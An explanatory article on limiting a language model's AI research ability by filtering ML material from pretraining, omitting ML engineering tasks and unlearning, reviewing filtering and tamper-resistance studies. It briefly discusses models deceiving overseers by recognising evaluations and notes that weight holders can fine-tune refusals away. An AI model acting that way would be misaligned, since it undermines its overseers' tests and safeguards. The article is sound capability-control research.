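# Withholding machine learning research data and training tasks to limit AI research ability

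## What withholding research data and tasks means

Withholding research data and training tasks is a proposed way to make a language model poor at AI research while leaving it good at most other things. The developer keeps machine learning papers and code out of the model's training data, gives it no practice at machine learning engineering, or removes the relevant knowledge after training. The developer hopes the model will still write ordinary software and reason well but be of little use to anyone trying to build a better model. It is an open question whether AI research ability can be separated from general programming and reasoning ability.

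AI research ability is how well a model can build better AI systems, which involves designing, running and interpreting machine learning experiments and engineering the training runs that produce new models. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, splits this work between two jobs at AI companies. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments and try to explain unexpected results. Research engineers write the code, watch for crashes, fix bugs and look for efficiency gains. In a 2026 essay, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, make nearly the same distinction, between software engineering and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying.

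Withholding the engineering half is awkward because much of it is the same programming that a developer wants its model to do for customers. Some of it is already routine. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes using a single prompt, as an ordinary user, to ask an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The system did so without further help, and when he asked for improvements it tried several, apparently with some success. The resulting model was poor, as one would expect with so little computing power available.

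AI research ability attracts this attention because it can feed back into itself. A model that improves AI development brings forward its own successor, and the successor may be better still at the same work. Conitzer traces the thought to I. J. Good, who wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965; the current name is recursive self-improvement. Toner and colleagues see two dangers in it: people would supervise less of the research, and they would have less time to react to its results. Participants in their workshop disagreed widely about how likely a runaway process is, and Conitzer finds little direct evidence that a system could build a much more capable successor on its own. A milder effect is already measurable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that the models of Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had improved about 1.9 times as fast since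 October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR put most of the acceleration down to AI, with human researchers still in charge, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### How a model acquires an ability

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, and training consists of adjusting them. Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model works through web pages, books, papers and code in small pieces called tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure shifts the weights to reduce the loss

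$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token that actually came next. The loss is high when the model gave the true next token a low probability. To predict the next line of a paper on learning rates, a model has to encode something about how learning rates behave, and over millions of documents this adds up to a great deal of knowledge that nobody set out to teach.

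Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the older form, people compare answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices and does the scoring. In the newer form, a program checks the result, for instance by running tests on a piece of code. A task with such an automatic score is called a training environment, and developers use many of them. One employee of a leading AI company told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new ones.

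Environments can contain machine learning engineering tasks, in which the model must train, tune or speed up another model. A typical task might give the model a slow training script and a fixed amount of computing time, then score the model on how quickly the script runs afterwards.

The three measures act at different points in this sequence. Data filtering comes before pretraining. A classifier scores each document or token for machine learning content, and the developer drops whatever scores too high, so the dropped text adds no term to the sum above. Leaving out tasks comes before reinforcement learning. The pretraining text may have described how to tune a neural network, but the model is never scored on doing it. Unlearning comes last and changes the weights of a model that already has the knowledge. It needs a forget set of examples of what the model should lose and a retain set of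 examples of what it should keep. The simplest version, gradient ascent, changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, whereas pretraining lowers the loss.

Filtering and unlearning are meant mostly to limit what a model knows, while leaving out tasks is meant to limit its practice. Using one of these methods without the others could easily fall short. A model that has never seen a machine learning paper might still learn a good deal about tuning by trial and error if its training environments reward tuning, and a model that has read every paper might need very little practice.

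### Where the idea comes from

AI safety researcher Stephen Casper set out the general idea in a December 2023 LessWrong post, *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023). He argued that a model for high-stakes use should know only what its application requires. He called such a model "safely scoped" and described two ways to get one. Passive scoping works like a whitelist and leaves the model incapable of anything outside its intended task, while active scoping works like a blacklist and removes particular abilities. Withholding AI research ability from an otherwise general model is a blacklist, although the post lists one of the tools for it, careful selection of the training data, among the passive methods.

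Casper based his case on the poor results of the usual approach, in which developers pretrained a model on nearly everything and then fine-tuned its behavior. Fine-tuning acts on the model's outputs and puts little pressure on its underlying knowledge. He cited several studies of model internals which suggested that fine-tuning adds something like a thin wrapper around the mechanisms from pretraining, and other work in which as few as ten examples undid a model's safety training.

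Casper's first draft listed two kinds of thing to remove, facts and tendencies. Thomas Kwa objected in the comments that coding knowledge is neither, since it does not reduce to a list of facts. Casper then added skills as a third kind, noting that he knew of little work on editing them. In the same comment, Kwa gave the highest priority to removing abilities that would increase the damage an advanced AI could do. His examples included the ability to self-improve, which connects the proposal to AI research. He left open which of these removals would be feasible. Another commenter, aog, pointed out an important gap in research on unlearning, which had mostly tried to erase the influence of individual data points, whereas a dangerous ability may come from many documents that are each harmless.

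A more literal proposal comes from the blog post *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*. It suggests removing the machine learning papers on the preprint server arXiv from pretraining data, along with the main forums on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The author guesses that this crude filter would catch about 80% of the relevant material. The aim, however, is a model that knows too little about its own training and its overseers' tests to deceive them, so a model that could not recognise an evaluation would count as a success even if it could still speed up a training run. The author concedes that training on code seems to help models reason and that machine learning papers might do the same, but says that if so, the developer should accept the loss of general ability.

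### Withholding and blocking

Withholding research data and training tasks is meant to keep a model from learning an ability, so that the ability isn't there to recover later. Most current limits on AI systems instead block the use of abilities the model already has. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, and a classifier at serving time checks requests or answers and stops those it flags. Both methods leave the ability in the weights. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on filtering biological knowledge out of pretraining data, notes that anyone who holds the weights can easily fine-tune refusals away.

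*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods of capability control into three layers. Data-based control shapes what the model trains on, learning-based control changes its weights or internal representations through training, and system-based control puts guardrails around the finished system. Data filtering is data-based, and so is leaving out tasks if that layer includes data for the later training stages, as it does in the paper. Classifiers at serving time are system-based. Unlearning is learning-based, like refusal training, but it may only suppress an ability rather than remove it. The paper cites growing evidence that unlearning often leaves traces from which the knowledge can be recovered.

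Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained small models with medicine as the unwanted subject and measured tamper resistance, meaning how much further training it takes to restore what the developer removed. At about one billion parameters, a model trained on filtered data needed roughly 0.10 million tokens of biomedical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Adding unlearning after filtering raised the requirement to only 1.47 times that amount. When they instead interleaved gradient ascent with pretraining from the start, the requirement rose about twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens. The timing of the intervention therefore matters a good deal, at least for medical knowledge in small models. But even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining, which is not much of an obstacle for someone who has both the weights and the documents, and machine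 learning papers are no harder to find than medical ones.

Withholding has weaknesses that blocking does not. Filtering requires the developer to find almost every document that teaches the ability, and a developer who discovers a gap after training may have to train again. A model can also regain the ability by combining the harmless knowledge it kept, or by reading the missing papers when a user pastes them into the conversation. Casper anticipated this in 2023 and wanted a scoped model to fail even an open-book test. Siddiqui and colleagues think guardrails on the running system suit this problem best, and they recommend using all three layers together. They answer the objection that knowledge in large models is too entangled to remove cleanly by arguing that making it harder to recover has some value by itself. That argument is persuasive when the knowledge is being recovered by an outsider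 with a small budget, but much less so when it is being recovered by a company whose business is training models.

### Denying outsiders and denying oneself

Withholding can serve two aims, which call for different measures. One aim a developer may have is to keep AI research ability from outside users. If those users can reach the model only through the developer's own servers, blocking requests may be enough, because users have no access to the weights. For example, Willison (2026) reported on his blog that Anthropic limited the help Claude Fable 5 gives with frontier AI development in June 2026. If the developer publishes the weights, users can remove the classifier that blocks requests and train the model to stop refusing. Siddiqui and colleagues regard control of the training data as the most robust defence in that situation.

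The other aim is for the developer to deny itself the ability. In a thread that Willison reproduced, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that if a company wants to slow recursive self-improvement and has the best model, it should stop using that model for frontier AI work and let everyone else have it. (Howard does not want a slowdown himself; he was objecting to what he saw as inconsistency.) He claimed that the frontier would then stand still, but a rival with access to the best model could use it to build a better one. He is right, though, that limiting customers does not limit the developer's own research. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them, and the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic came from unreleased internal models. Filtering only the public model's data would not affect this internal work.

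A developer's decision to withhold the ability from itself is also harder to enforce. The developer owns the weights, the papers and the computers, and it employs people who know how to restore the ability. Tamper resistance would do little to stop it, except that restoring the ability would take a deliberate training run, which an inspector might notice. So far developers have restrained themselves through rules on use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help to improve future ones. The wait does not reduce the model's research ability. If the model lacked that ability, the developer could not simply allow it to do AI research later, but would also lose a valuable assistant. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential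 AI development* argues that companies could still make major profits from AI that cannot do AI research.

### The missing experiment

As of 4 December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that withholds machine learning research from a model and measures its remaining research ability. The closest studies use other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data, and their largest models then performed in medicine like models trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out knowledge relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. AI companies may know more than they have published. Several have mentioned filtering harmful material from their data, but EleutherAI complained when announcing *Deep Ignorance*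 that none of them had described the method, the amount removed or the measured effect.

Medicine and biology are imperfect substitutes for machine learning research. Glarou and Jaggi define their target as a capability that a model can learn only from the subject's own data. Knowledge of drug interactions fits that definition well. Debugging a training run fits it less well, because ordinary programming already teaches part of the skill. Filtering also harmed neighbouring subjects. In the billion-parameter model, removing medical documents raised the loss on medical questions by 1.27 and on biology questions by 0.44, compared with 0.03 for general knowledge. The neighbours of machine learning are programming, statistics and mathematics, which are among the abilities a developer would most want to preserve.

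## Choosing which data and tasks to withhold

Before training starts, the developer has to decide what counts as machine learning material, and the boundary is unclear. A workable approach is to sort the material by how directly it supports frontier AI development, and then to consider who else needs each kind.

### Four tiers of material

General mathematics, statistics and programming are the subjects furthest from frontier AI research. Material on linear algebra, probability and Python is found throughout textbooks, lecture notes, programming forums and the mathematics and statistics categories of arXiv. Machine learning requires these subjects, but so do engineering, economics and most office software. Removing them would ruin the model for nearly every customer, so a realistic list of data to withhold excludes them.

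The ordinary use of machine learning libraries is a harder case. A hospital analyst might fit a model to patient records with scikit-learn, a popular Python library, and a shop might add an off-the-shelf language model to its website. Library documentation, tutorials, question-and-answer forums and code notebooks teach this kind of work, as do physics or biology papers that use machine learning as a tool. Withholding this text would hurt paying customers and scientists who have no interest in building better AI. But it also teaches the basic routine of training a model, testing it on unseen data and adjusting it, which frontier researchers follow too.

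The literature on large-scale training is smaller. It covers code for accelerators (the specialised chips, mostly GPUs, on which models train), methods for splitting one training run across thousands of chips, and ways to recover when some of them fail. Much of the public code is in a few repositories, such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, and many of the papers are in arXiv's distributed computing category, cs.DC. Weather forecasters program the same chips, and database engineers deal with the same kinds of failure. A developer could therefore withhold data on the training frameworks with little harm to the model's other abilities, but withholding all data on GPU programming or distributed systems would harm them considerably more.

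Research papers, experiment logs and training recipes are the data most directly useful for frontier AI development. The papers are concentrated in a few arXiv categories, mainly cs.LG (machine learning), cs.CL (language), cs.CV (vision) and stat.ML. Logs and recipes appear in repositories, technical reports and company blogs. Meta, for example, published the logbook of its 2022 model OPT-175B. Few people outside the field need this material, though AI safety researchers do. The most useful records are probably the ones AI companies never publish, and a developer can withhold its own by leaving them out of the training data.

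These tiers overlap. *CLICKER* (2021) is a classification scheme for teaching material in computational linguistics. Its 271 topics include recurrent neural networks, but also logistic regression, optimization and expectation maximization, which are standard tools in statistics. A developer who withheld every topic on the list would also withhold some of the material taught in a statistics degree.

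Training environments are easier to sort than documents because somebody built each environment, or had a model build it, and chose how to score it, while a corpus holds billions of pages that nobody at the company has read. A machine learning engineering task clearly belongs on the list of tasks to withhold, and fixing a bug in a plotting library clearly doesn't. Other tasks are harder to classify, such as repairing the data loader in a machine learning repository, which is scored with ordinary software tests, or speeding up a matrix multiplication that both physics simulations and language models use.

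### How much machine learning text there is

The large open corpora that come with subject labels have no label for machine learning, so its share can only be guessed. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a dataset of 24 trillion tokens from the company Essential AI, gives each web page a subject code modelled on the Dewey Decimal system used in libraries. In a sample of about 105 million pages, computer science and software engineering together accounted for 7.5% and mathematics for 0.5%. The 7.5% may leave out some machine learning, because artificial intelligence has a separate Dewey number.

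Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of web text by topic and by format. Science and technology, which included mathematics and statistics, made up 4.1% of the corpus and software development about 2%. By format, academic writing made up 2.7%, tutorials 3.6%, question-and-answer forums 0.8% and documentation 0.6%. Their paper is about choosing data to train language models, which makes it a strong candidate for withholding, but they note that it would be classed as academic writing on science and technology. Filtering by these categories would therefore not separate it from papers on chemistry.

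Half a percent seems a fair guess for machine learning's share of web text, but developers also train on code repositories and archives of papers, where the share must be higher. The material is also spread over many kinds of document. *TutorialBank* (2018), a hand-compiled catalogue of resources on language technology and related fields, lists 2,079 tutorials, 1,014 software libraries and 126 lectures among its 6,256 entries. Papers and surveys make up only a quarter. The number of tutorials is inflated because the collectors were looking for teaching material, but the count still casts some doubt on the earlier guess that arXiv papers and alignment forums hold about 80% of what matters, since tutorials repeat much of what the papers contain.

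### Narrow and broad lists

A narrow list would cover research records and large-scale training code. A broad one would add the ordinary use of machine learning, and perhaps the statistics and numerical programming closest to it. The narrow list does little harm to the model's other abilities, but it leaves the model with textbooks and tutorials that explain the main ideas, and a model that reasons well may work out much of the rest.

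The broad list removes some text that models seem to learn a lot from. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mixture of web text that would most help a model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The search could raise any category to at most 6.5 times its natural share, and it raised science and technology to 6.4 times and academic writing to 6.2 times. A model of about a billion parameters trained on this mixture scored 33.2% on MMLU, against 30.3% for one trained on the ordinary corpus. On a set of difficult school science questions, it scored 40.9% against 34.0%. These gains don't measure how much a broad list would hurt a model, because Wettig and colleagues added text and removed none, and because machine learning is only a small part of these categories. But they suggest that removing the wrong text from this part of the corpus would substantially hurt a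 model's performance.

Another experiment bears on whether the list should include code. For *Essential-Web v1.0*, Essential AI took a 2.3-billion-parameter model trained on equal parts web text and Python, and trained it further on Python mixed with various selections of web pages. With the best selection of pages about programming and mathematics, the model scored 47.0% on computer science questions, compared with 32.0% with general web text, but its ability to write working programs hardly changed. The model apparently learned facts about computing from the web pages and how to program from the code. If the same is true of machine learning knowledge and skills, a developer who withheld papers and tutorials but kept code repositories would get a model that knows little about training runs but can still write the scripts for them. The evidence is shaky, however, because the model scored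 only 29.0% on the same questions with a different selection of programming pages.

A sensible list of data and tasks to withhold would probably cover research on large models and the engineering of large training runs in any format, including forum threads and configuration files. It would exclude routine uses of machine learning in other fields, such as a biologist's scikit-learn notebook.

### Labelling the material

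The easiest way to apply such a list is by source. The developer drops certain arXiv categories and a set of named repositories, and an outsider can check the result. Most of the web is not divided so conveniently. Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 web domains with more than a thousand pages each in their 200 billion tokens, and another 14.7 million with fewer.

Filtering by keyword covers small sites but doesn't distinguish between different meanings of the same word. "Transformer" can mean a neural network or a piece of electrical equipment, and most pages about "training" are about training people rather than models. Rathi and Radford give the example of "virus", which can be a medical or a computer security term depending on the words around it.

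A classifier learns from labelled examples. Essential AI built a simple one for mathematics with fastText, a program that judges a text mainly by its words and word fragments. *Essential-Web v1.0* reports that at a high threshold, the classifier caught 74.6% of the pages from known mathematics sites and selected 3.8% of the whole sample. A lower threshold caught 98.5% but selected 47.9% of the sample. When a language model read the pages and assigned subject codes, it caught 98.0% and selected only 0.5%. Essential AI was choosing pages to keep, but a developer who used the fastText classifier to withhold nearly all the mathematics would have to remove nearly half the sample.

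The comparison is somewhat biased toward the language model, because Essential AI did not try to refine the fastText classifier. The catch rates also come from 42 hand-picked web addresses whose pages were almost all mathematical, so they are weak evidence of how well a filter catches mathematical passages on sites that mainly cover other subjects. A filter for machine learning content would be most likely to miss machine learning passages on such sites.

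A language model's labels also depend on the categories it can choose from. The prompt behind *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), a mathematics dataset, offers seven: mathematics, computer science, physics, statistics, chemistry, economics and other. *Nemotron-CC-Math* changed any answer outside this list to "other", so even a correct answer of "machine learning" would have been lost. Finer categories help only if the model can apply them consistently. Essential AI compared its labelling model with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when labels always match and 0 when they match no more often than chance. Kappa was 0.88 for broad fields such as science, 0.81 for subjects such as mathematics and 0.64 for subdivisions such as algebra. Separating work that advances machine learning from work that uses it requires a distinction at least as fine as those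 subdivisions.

Large models are too slow to label a whole corpus, so Essential AI and Wettig and colleagues each used one to label a sample, then trained a small model to reproduce its labels. Essential AI's small model ran about 50 times as fast as the large one but still needed roughly 90,000 GPU-hours to label 23.6 billion pages. On pages where the large model was confident, Wettig and colleagues' small topic classifier agreed with it 93.5% of the time overall and 87.1% of the time for the worst topic. A developer would need to check accuracy separately on pages near the boundary between machine learning and other topics, because an average over all topics would hide a poor result there.

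Rathi and Radford flipped some of their medical classifier's labels at random and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They also point out that the classifier finds text that contains medical knowledge, while they want to remove text that improves a model's medical ability, some of which may not look medical. More accurate labels would not fix this mismatch, which is probably greater for machine learning. For example, a carefully written physics simulation contains no machine learning, but it could teach a model a lot about debugging long numerical runs.

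### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A corpus has 10 trillion tokens, of which 0.5%, or 50 billion, concern machine learning. A classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The developer removes every flagged token, which takes out 47.5 billion machine learning tokens and 99.5 billion others, and leaves 2.5 billion machine learning tokens in the corpus. About two thirds of the removed tokens are therefore not about machine learning, even though the classifier is right about 99% of the time.

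This happens because the target is so rare. If $p$ is the target's share of the corpus, $r$ the fraction of it that the classifier catches and $f$ the fraction of other text that it wrongly flags, then the target's share of the removed text, called precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.005$, $r = 0.95$ and $f = 0.01$, precision is 32%.

The developer can move the threshold. To see what happens, suppose that the classifier's scores for machine learning text and for other text follow two bell curves of equal width, placed far enough apart to give the 95% and 1% above. Stricter and looser thresholds then give these results, with tokens in billions:

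| Target caught | Other text flagged | Target removed | Target missed | Other text removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.1% | 40.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 80% |
| 95% | 1% | 47.5 | 2.5 | 99.5 | 32% |
| 99% | 5% | 49.5 | 0.5 | 497.5 | 9% |
| 99.6% | 10% | 49.8 | 0.2 | 995 | 5% |

Each step removes more other tokens than the last for every extra machine learning token removed. The ratio is about 13 to 1 going from 81% to 95%, about 200 to 1 going from 95% to 99%, and about 1,500 to 1 for the final step.

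Losing 99.5 billion tokens out of 10 trillion would be harmless if the classifier's mistakes were random, but they will be concentrated in the text that most resembles machine learning, which is statistics, numerical code and applied mathematics. If mathematics made up 0.5% of this corpus, as it does of the pages in Essential AI's sample, the wrongly flagged text would be twice as large as all the mathematics in it.

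The 2.5 billion missed tokens may also matter, since they are 25,000 times the 0.10 million tokens that brought Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model level with an unfiltered one. The comparison is loose, because those 0.10 million tokens were concentrated at the end of training, whereas the missed tokens would be scattered through pretraining. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. In large enough models, more aggressive filtering gave a better trade-off between removing medical ability and keeping other abilities, although it made the models somewhat worse at everything. A developer with data to spare might accept that, but developers usually have little high-quality technical text to spare.

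### Forget sets without experts

For unlearning, the developer needs only a forget set that represents the subject well, rather than every relevant document. Experts normally put this set together by hand. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, had a language model write it from only the subject's name. GPT-4o-mini first split the subject into 10 subdomains. For each subdomain, it listed 20 points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, for a total of 800. It then wrote five short textbook chapters on each point, and the researchers kept the 20,000 longest sentences from the 4,000 chapters.

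They tested the sets on biosecurity, cybersecurity and the Harry Potter novels, using two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and three unlearning methods. Their score was

$$U = -\tfrac{1}{2}S_f + \tfrac{1}{2}S_r$$

where $S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on the unwanted subject and $S_r$ the average percentage change on general tests. A high score means that the model lost the subject and kept the rest. Averaged over both models and all three methods, the results for the two hazardous subjects were:

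| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by experts | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| Generated textbook | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Picked from existing corpora by a language model | 14.5 | 7.4 |
| Generated from a single keyword prompt | 8.7 | 14.1 |

The generated textbook performed nearly as well as the experts' set overall and better on cybersecurity. It also outperformed documents that a language model had selected from existing corpora, perhaps because real documents contain so much unrelated material. Variety seems to explain part of its success. Without the intermediate steps, the biosecurity score fell to between 12.7 and 14.2, though the cybersecurity score barely changed. A strong outside model may not be necessary, since sets written by the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral often worked as well as those from GPT-4o-mini.

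Cybersecurity is the closest of these subjects to machine learning, and unlearning it did the worst unintended damage. Zhu and colleagues also tested an existing cybersecurity forget set that other researchers had scraped from the web and filtered with simple rules. With one unlearning method, this set cut Mistral's score on grade-school math problems from 50.2% to 4.5%. The experts' set did similar damage with another method, so the choice of text was not the only cause. Still, unlearning technical writing can evidently damage basic reasoning as well.

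Zhu and colleagues did not try machine learning, and their recipe would need changes for it. With "machine learning" as the subject, the chapters for schoolchildren would mostly explain averages and fitting a line to points, which the developer wants the model to keep. Leaving those chapters out would fix that. A problem that is harder to fix is that textbooks describe how to tune a training run, while much of the ability is practical skill in doing it. A forget set for AI research would probably also need code and records of experiments, which overlap far more with ordinary programming than a textbook chapter does.

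## Filtering machine learning material out of pretraining

A developer with a list of what to withhold and a classifier to find it can remove that text, train a model on the rest and compare it with a model trained on everything. Four groups have published substantial experiments of this kind, though none removed machine learning material. *Deep Ignorance* removed biology relevant to weapons, and Rathi and Radford removed medical text. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the data of models that learn to predict protein sequences much as language models predict text.

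| Study | Parameters | Subject removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | Biology relevant to weapons | 8.4% of pretraining documents |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium", no figure given | Weapons of mass destruction | Not published |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medicine | 18% of documents, or single tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | Viral proteins | 0.11% to 4.8% of sequences |

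### The procedure

Developers usually screen the corpus in stages, because running even a small classifier on every document takes a lot of computation. *Deep Ignorance* started with a list of about 6,000 technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on risky biology. A simple program searched more than 400 million documents for these terms and passed the more than 90% that contained fewer than two. A small classifier could then check the remaining documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, and the classifier used under 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

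In practice the team relied mostly on the word list, dropping every document it flagged from the first 500 billion tokens of training. The classifier affected only the last 50 billion tokens, a closing phase for which developers choose better and more specialised text. For this phase, *Deep Ignorance* compared two filters. The "strong" filter again dropped every document the list flagged (9.36% of the total), while the "weak" filter dropped only those the classifier also flagged (4.96%).

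The developer then has to replace the removed text, or the filtered model will be worse simply because it trained on less. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger pool, so both models saw the same number of examples. *Deep Ignorance* trained its filtered models on some of the remaining text a second time.

A classifier can score well in testing and still filter pretraining data badly. Chen and colleagues built six classifiers and tested most of them on artificial documents, using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are actually harmful. A large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.96 when prompted with a written definition of harmful content, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But when they used the large model to check the small one's decisions, the filter failed, and the model trained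 on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained without filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer filtering machine learning text would therefore want to train small trial models on the filtered data before a full run.

Filtering can drop whole documents or only parts of them. Rathi and Radford trained a classifier that scores each token in context, and they tried two ways of using it. With loss masking, a flagged token stays in the model's input, but the model's prediction of that token doesn't count toward the loss. Removal also replaces the token in the input with a placeholder.

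In Rathi and Radford's corpus, the document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token. A document filter therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still lets through many medical fragments, which models can learn from. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, picked up basic French from stray quotations. In their tests with 521-million-parameter models, filtering by token reduced performance in biology less than filtering by document did, for the same reduction in medicine.

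Machine learning text is probably at least as scattered. The manual for a weather-forecasting program might contain a single paragraph on how its developers tuned the learning rate, and a token filter could remove that paragraph and keep the rest. Code is harder to filter this way because a training script mixes file handling and command-line options with the lines that update the weights, and replacing those lines with placeholders breaks the program. Loss masking would keep the program whole, but the model would still process the lines it is not supposed to learn from.

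Filtering also has to start early. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training, in models of up to 521 million parameters. A developer can't expect much from filtering the remaining data if a model is half-trained and its earlier data included the machine learning literature.

### How much ability filtering removes

*Deep Ignorance* tested its models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. A model can score 46% on this test by always picking the longest answer, so the paper used 868 questions that three other models had failed to guess from the answers alone, and a harder format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. In the harder format, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the ordinary multiple-choice questions,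 they did worse than the unfiltered model but still had some success.

The team also had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the results into the last phase of training, hoping to make the model being trained confidently wrong. *Deep Ignorance* reports no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The false papers often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test.

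Chen and colleagues used questions from the same family of tests and got a smaller effect. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of 2.9 percentage points, which they describe as a 33% reduction. Random guessing scores 25% on a four-choice test, so they counted only the accuracy above 25%:

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The filtered model lost about 33% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Subtracting chance is reasonable, since a model that knows nothing should count as having lost everything. But the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, so small errors in either accuracy change the percentage considerably. Each accuracy has a margin of error of 0.4 points, and shifting both by that amount in opposite directions gives a loss of about 25% to 41%. The result is best read as evidence that filtering removed some of the small amount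 of knowledge the unfiltered model had.

Rathi and Radford's compute slowdown avoids this problem because it uses the loss on medical text, which varies smoothly even in models too weak to answer exam questions. They first trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted loss against training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations. On logarithmic axes the points lie close to a straight line, so the loss $L_b$ of an unfiltered model trained with compute $C$ is roughly

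$$L_b(C) = kC^{-\alpha}$$

for some constants $k$ and $\alpha$. Suppose that a filtered model trained with compute $C_f$ has a medical loss of $L_f$. The line gives the smaller amount of compute, $C_b$, at which an unfiltered model would have the same loss. The slowdown is the ratio of the two:

$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b} = \left(\frac{L_f}{L_b(C_f)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

For Rathi and Radford's largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, $S$ was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. The appendix to their paper inverts this ratio, which would make the token removal figure about one seven-thousandth.

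These slowdown factors are much larger than the increases in loss behind them because the exponent $\alpha$ is small for language models. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, an illustrative value, a slowdown of 7,000 would correspond to a loss 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a slowdown of 30 to a loss 19% higher. When developers balance model size against the amount of text in the usual way, compute grows with the square of model size, so a 7,000-fold slowdown makes the 1.8-billion-parameter model about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series has 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the line below the range of sizes trained.

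Other tests support the finding, though. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two medical exams. When Rathi and Radford asked the models common health questions and had Claude judge the answers, token filtering reduced the rate of correct answers at least tenfold. Some answers were fluent but false, and others became repetitive. Document filtering again had a milder effect.

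The slowdown also grew with model size. More compute improved medical predictions faster in unfiltered models than in filtered ones. Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in protein models, which they scored by how well predicted effects of mutations correlated with laboratory measurements. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 for unfiltered models but by 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, the two kinds of model improved equally.

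### Effects on neighbouring subjects

General scores held up well in all four studies. With the weak filter, the *Deep Ignorance* models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The strong filter caused a slight fall on MMLU, which is a good result given that its crude word list also removed a great deal of harmless biology.

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in chemistry and biology, general knowledge, prose or code at the threshold they chose. Mathematics results were noisier, and filtering helped at some thresholds and hurt at others. They measured code by how well the model predicts existing programs, which is weak evidence of whether it can write new ones. Text about nerve agents also has almost nothing to do with programming, whereas a filter aimed at machine learning would target text much more closely related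 to it.

The effect of filtering on the nearest subject that the developer wants to keep is more informative. Rathi and Radford filtered out medical tokens, which slightly reduced their models' ability in biology, the nearest subject, but did not affect the rest of science or the humanities. Most of the text that taught the models medicine was recognisably medical, and biology had plenty of separate text. Programming also has plenty of separate text, but a growing share of good modern code trains or calls a neural network, so a machine learning filter could remove it.

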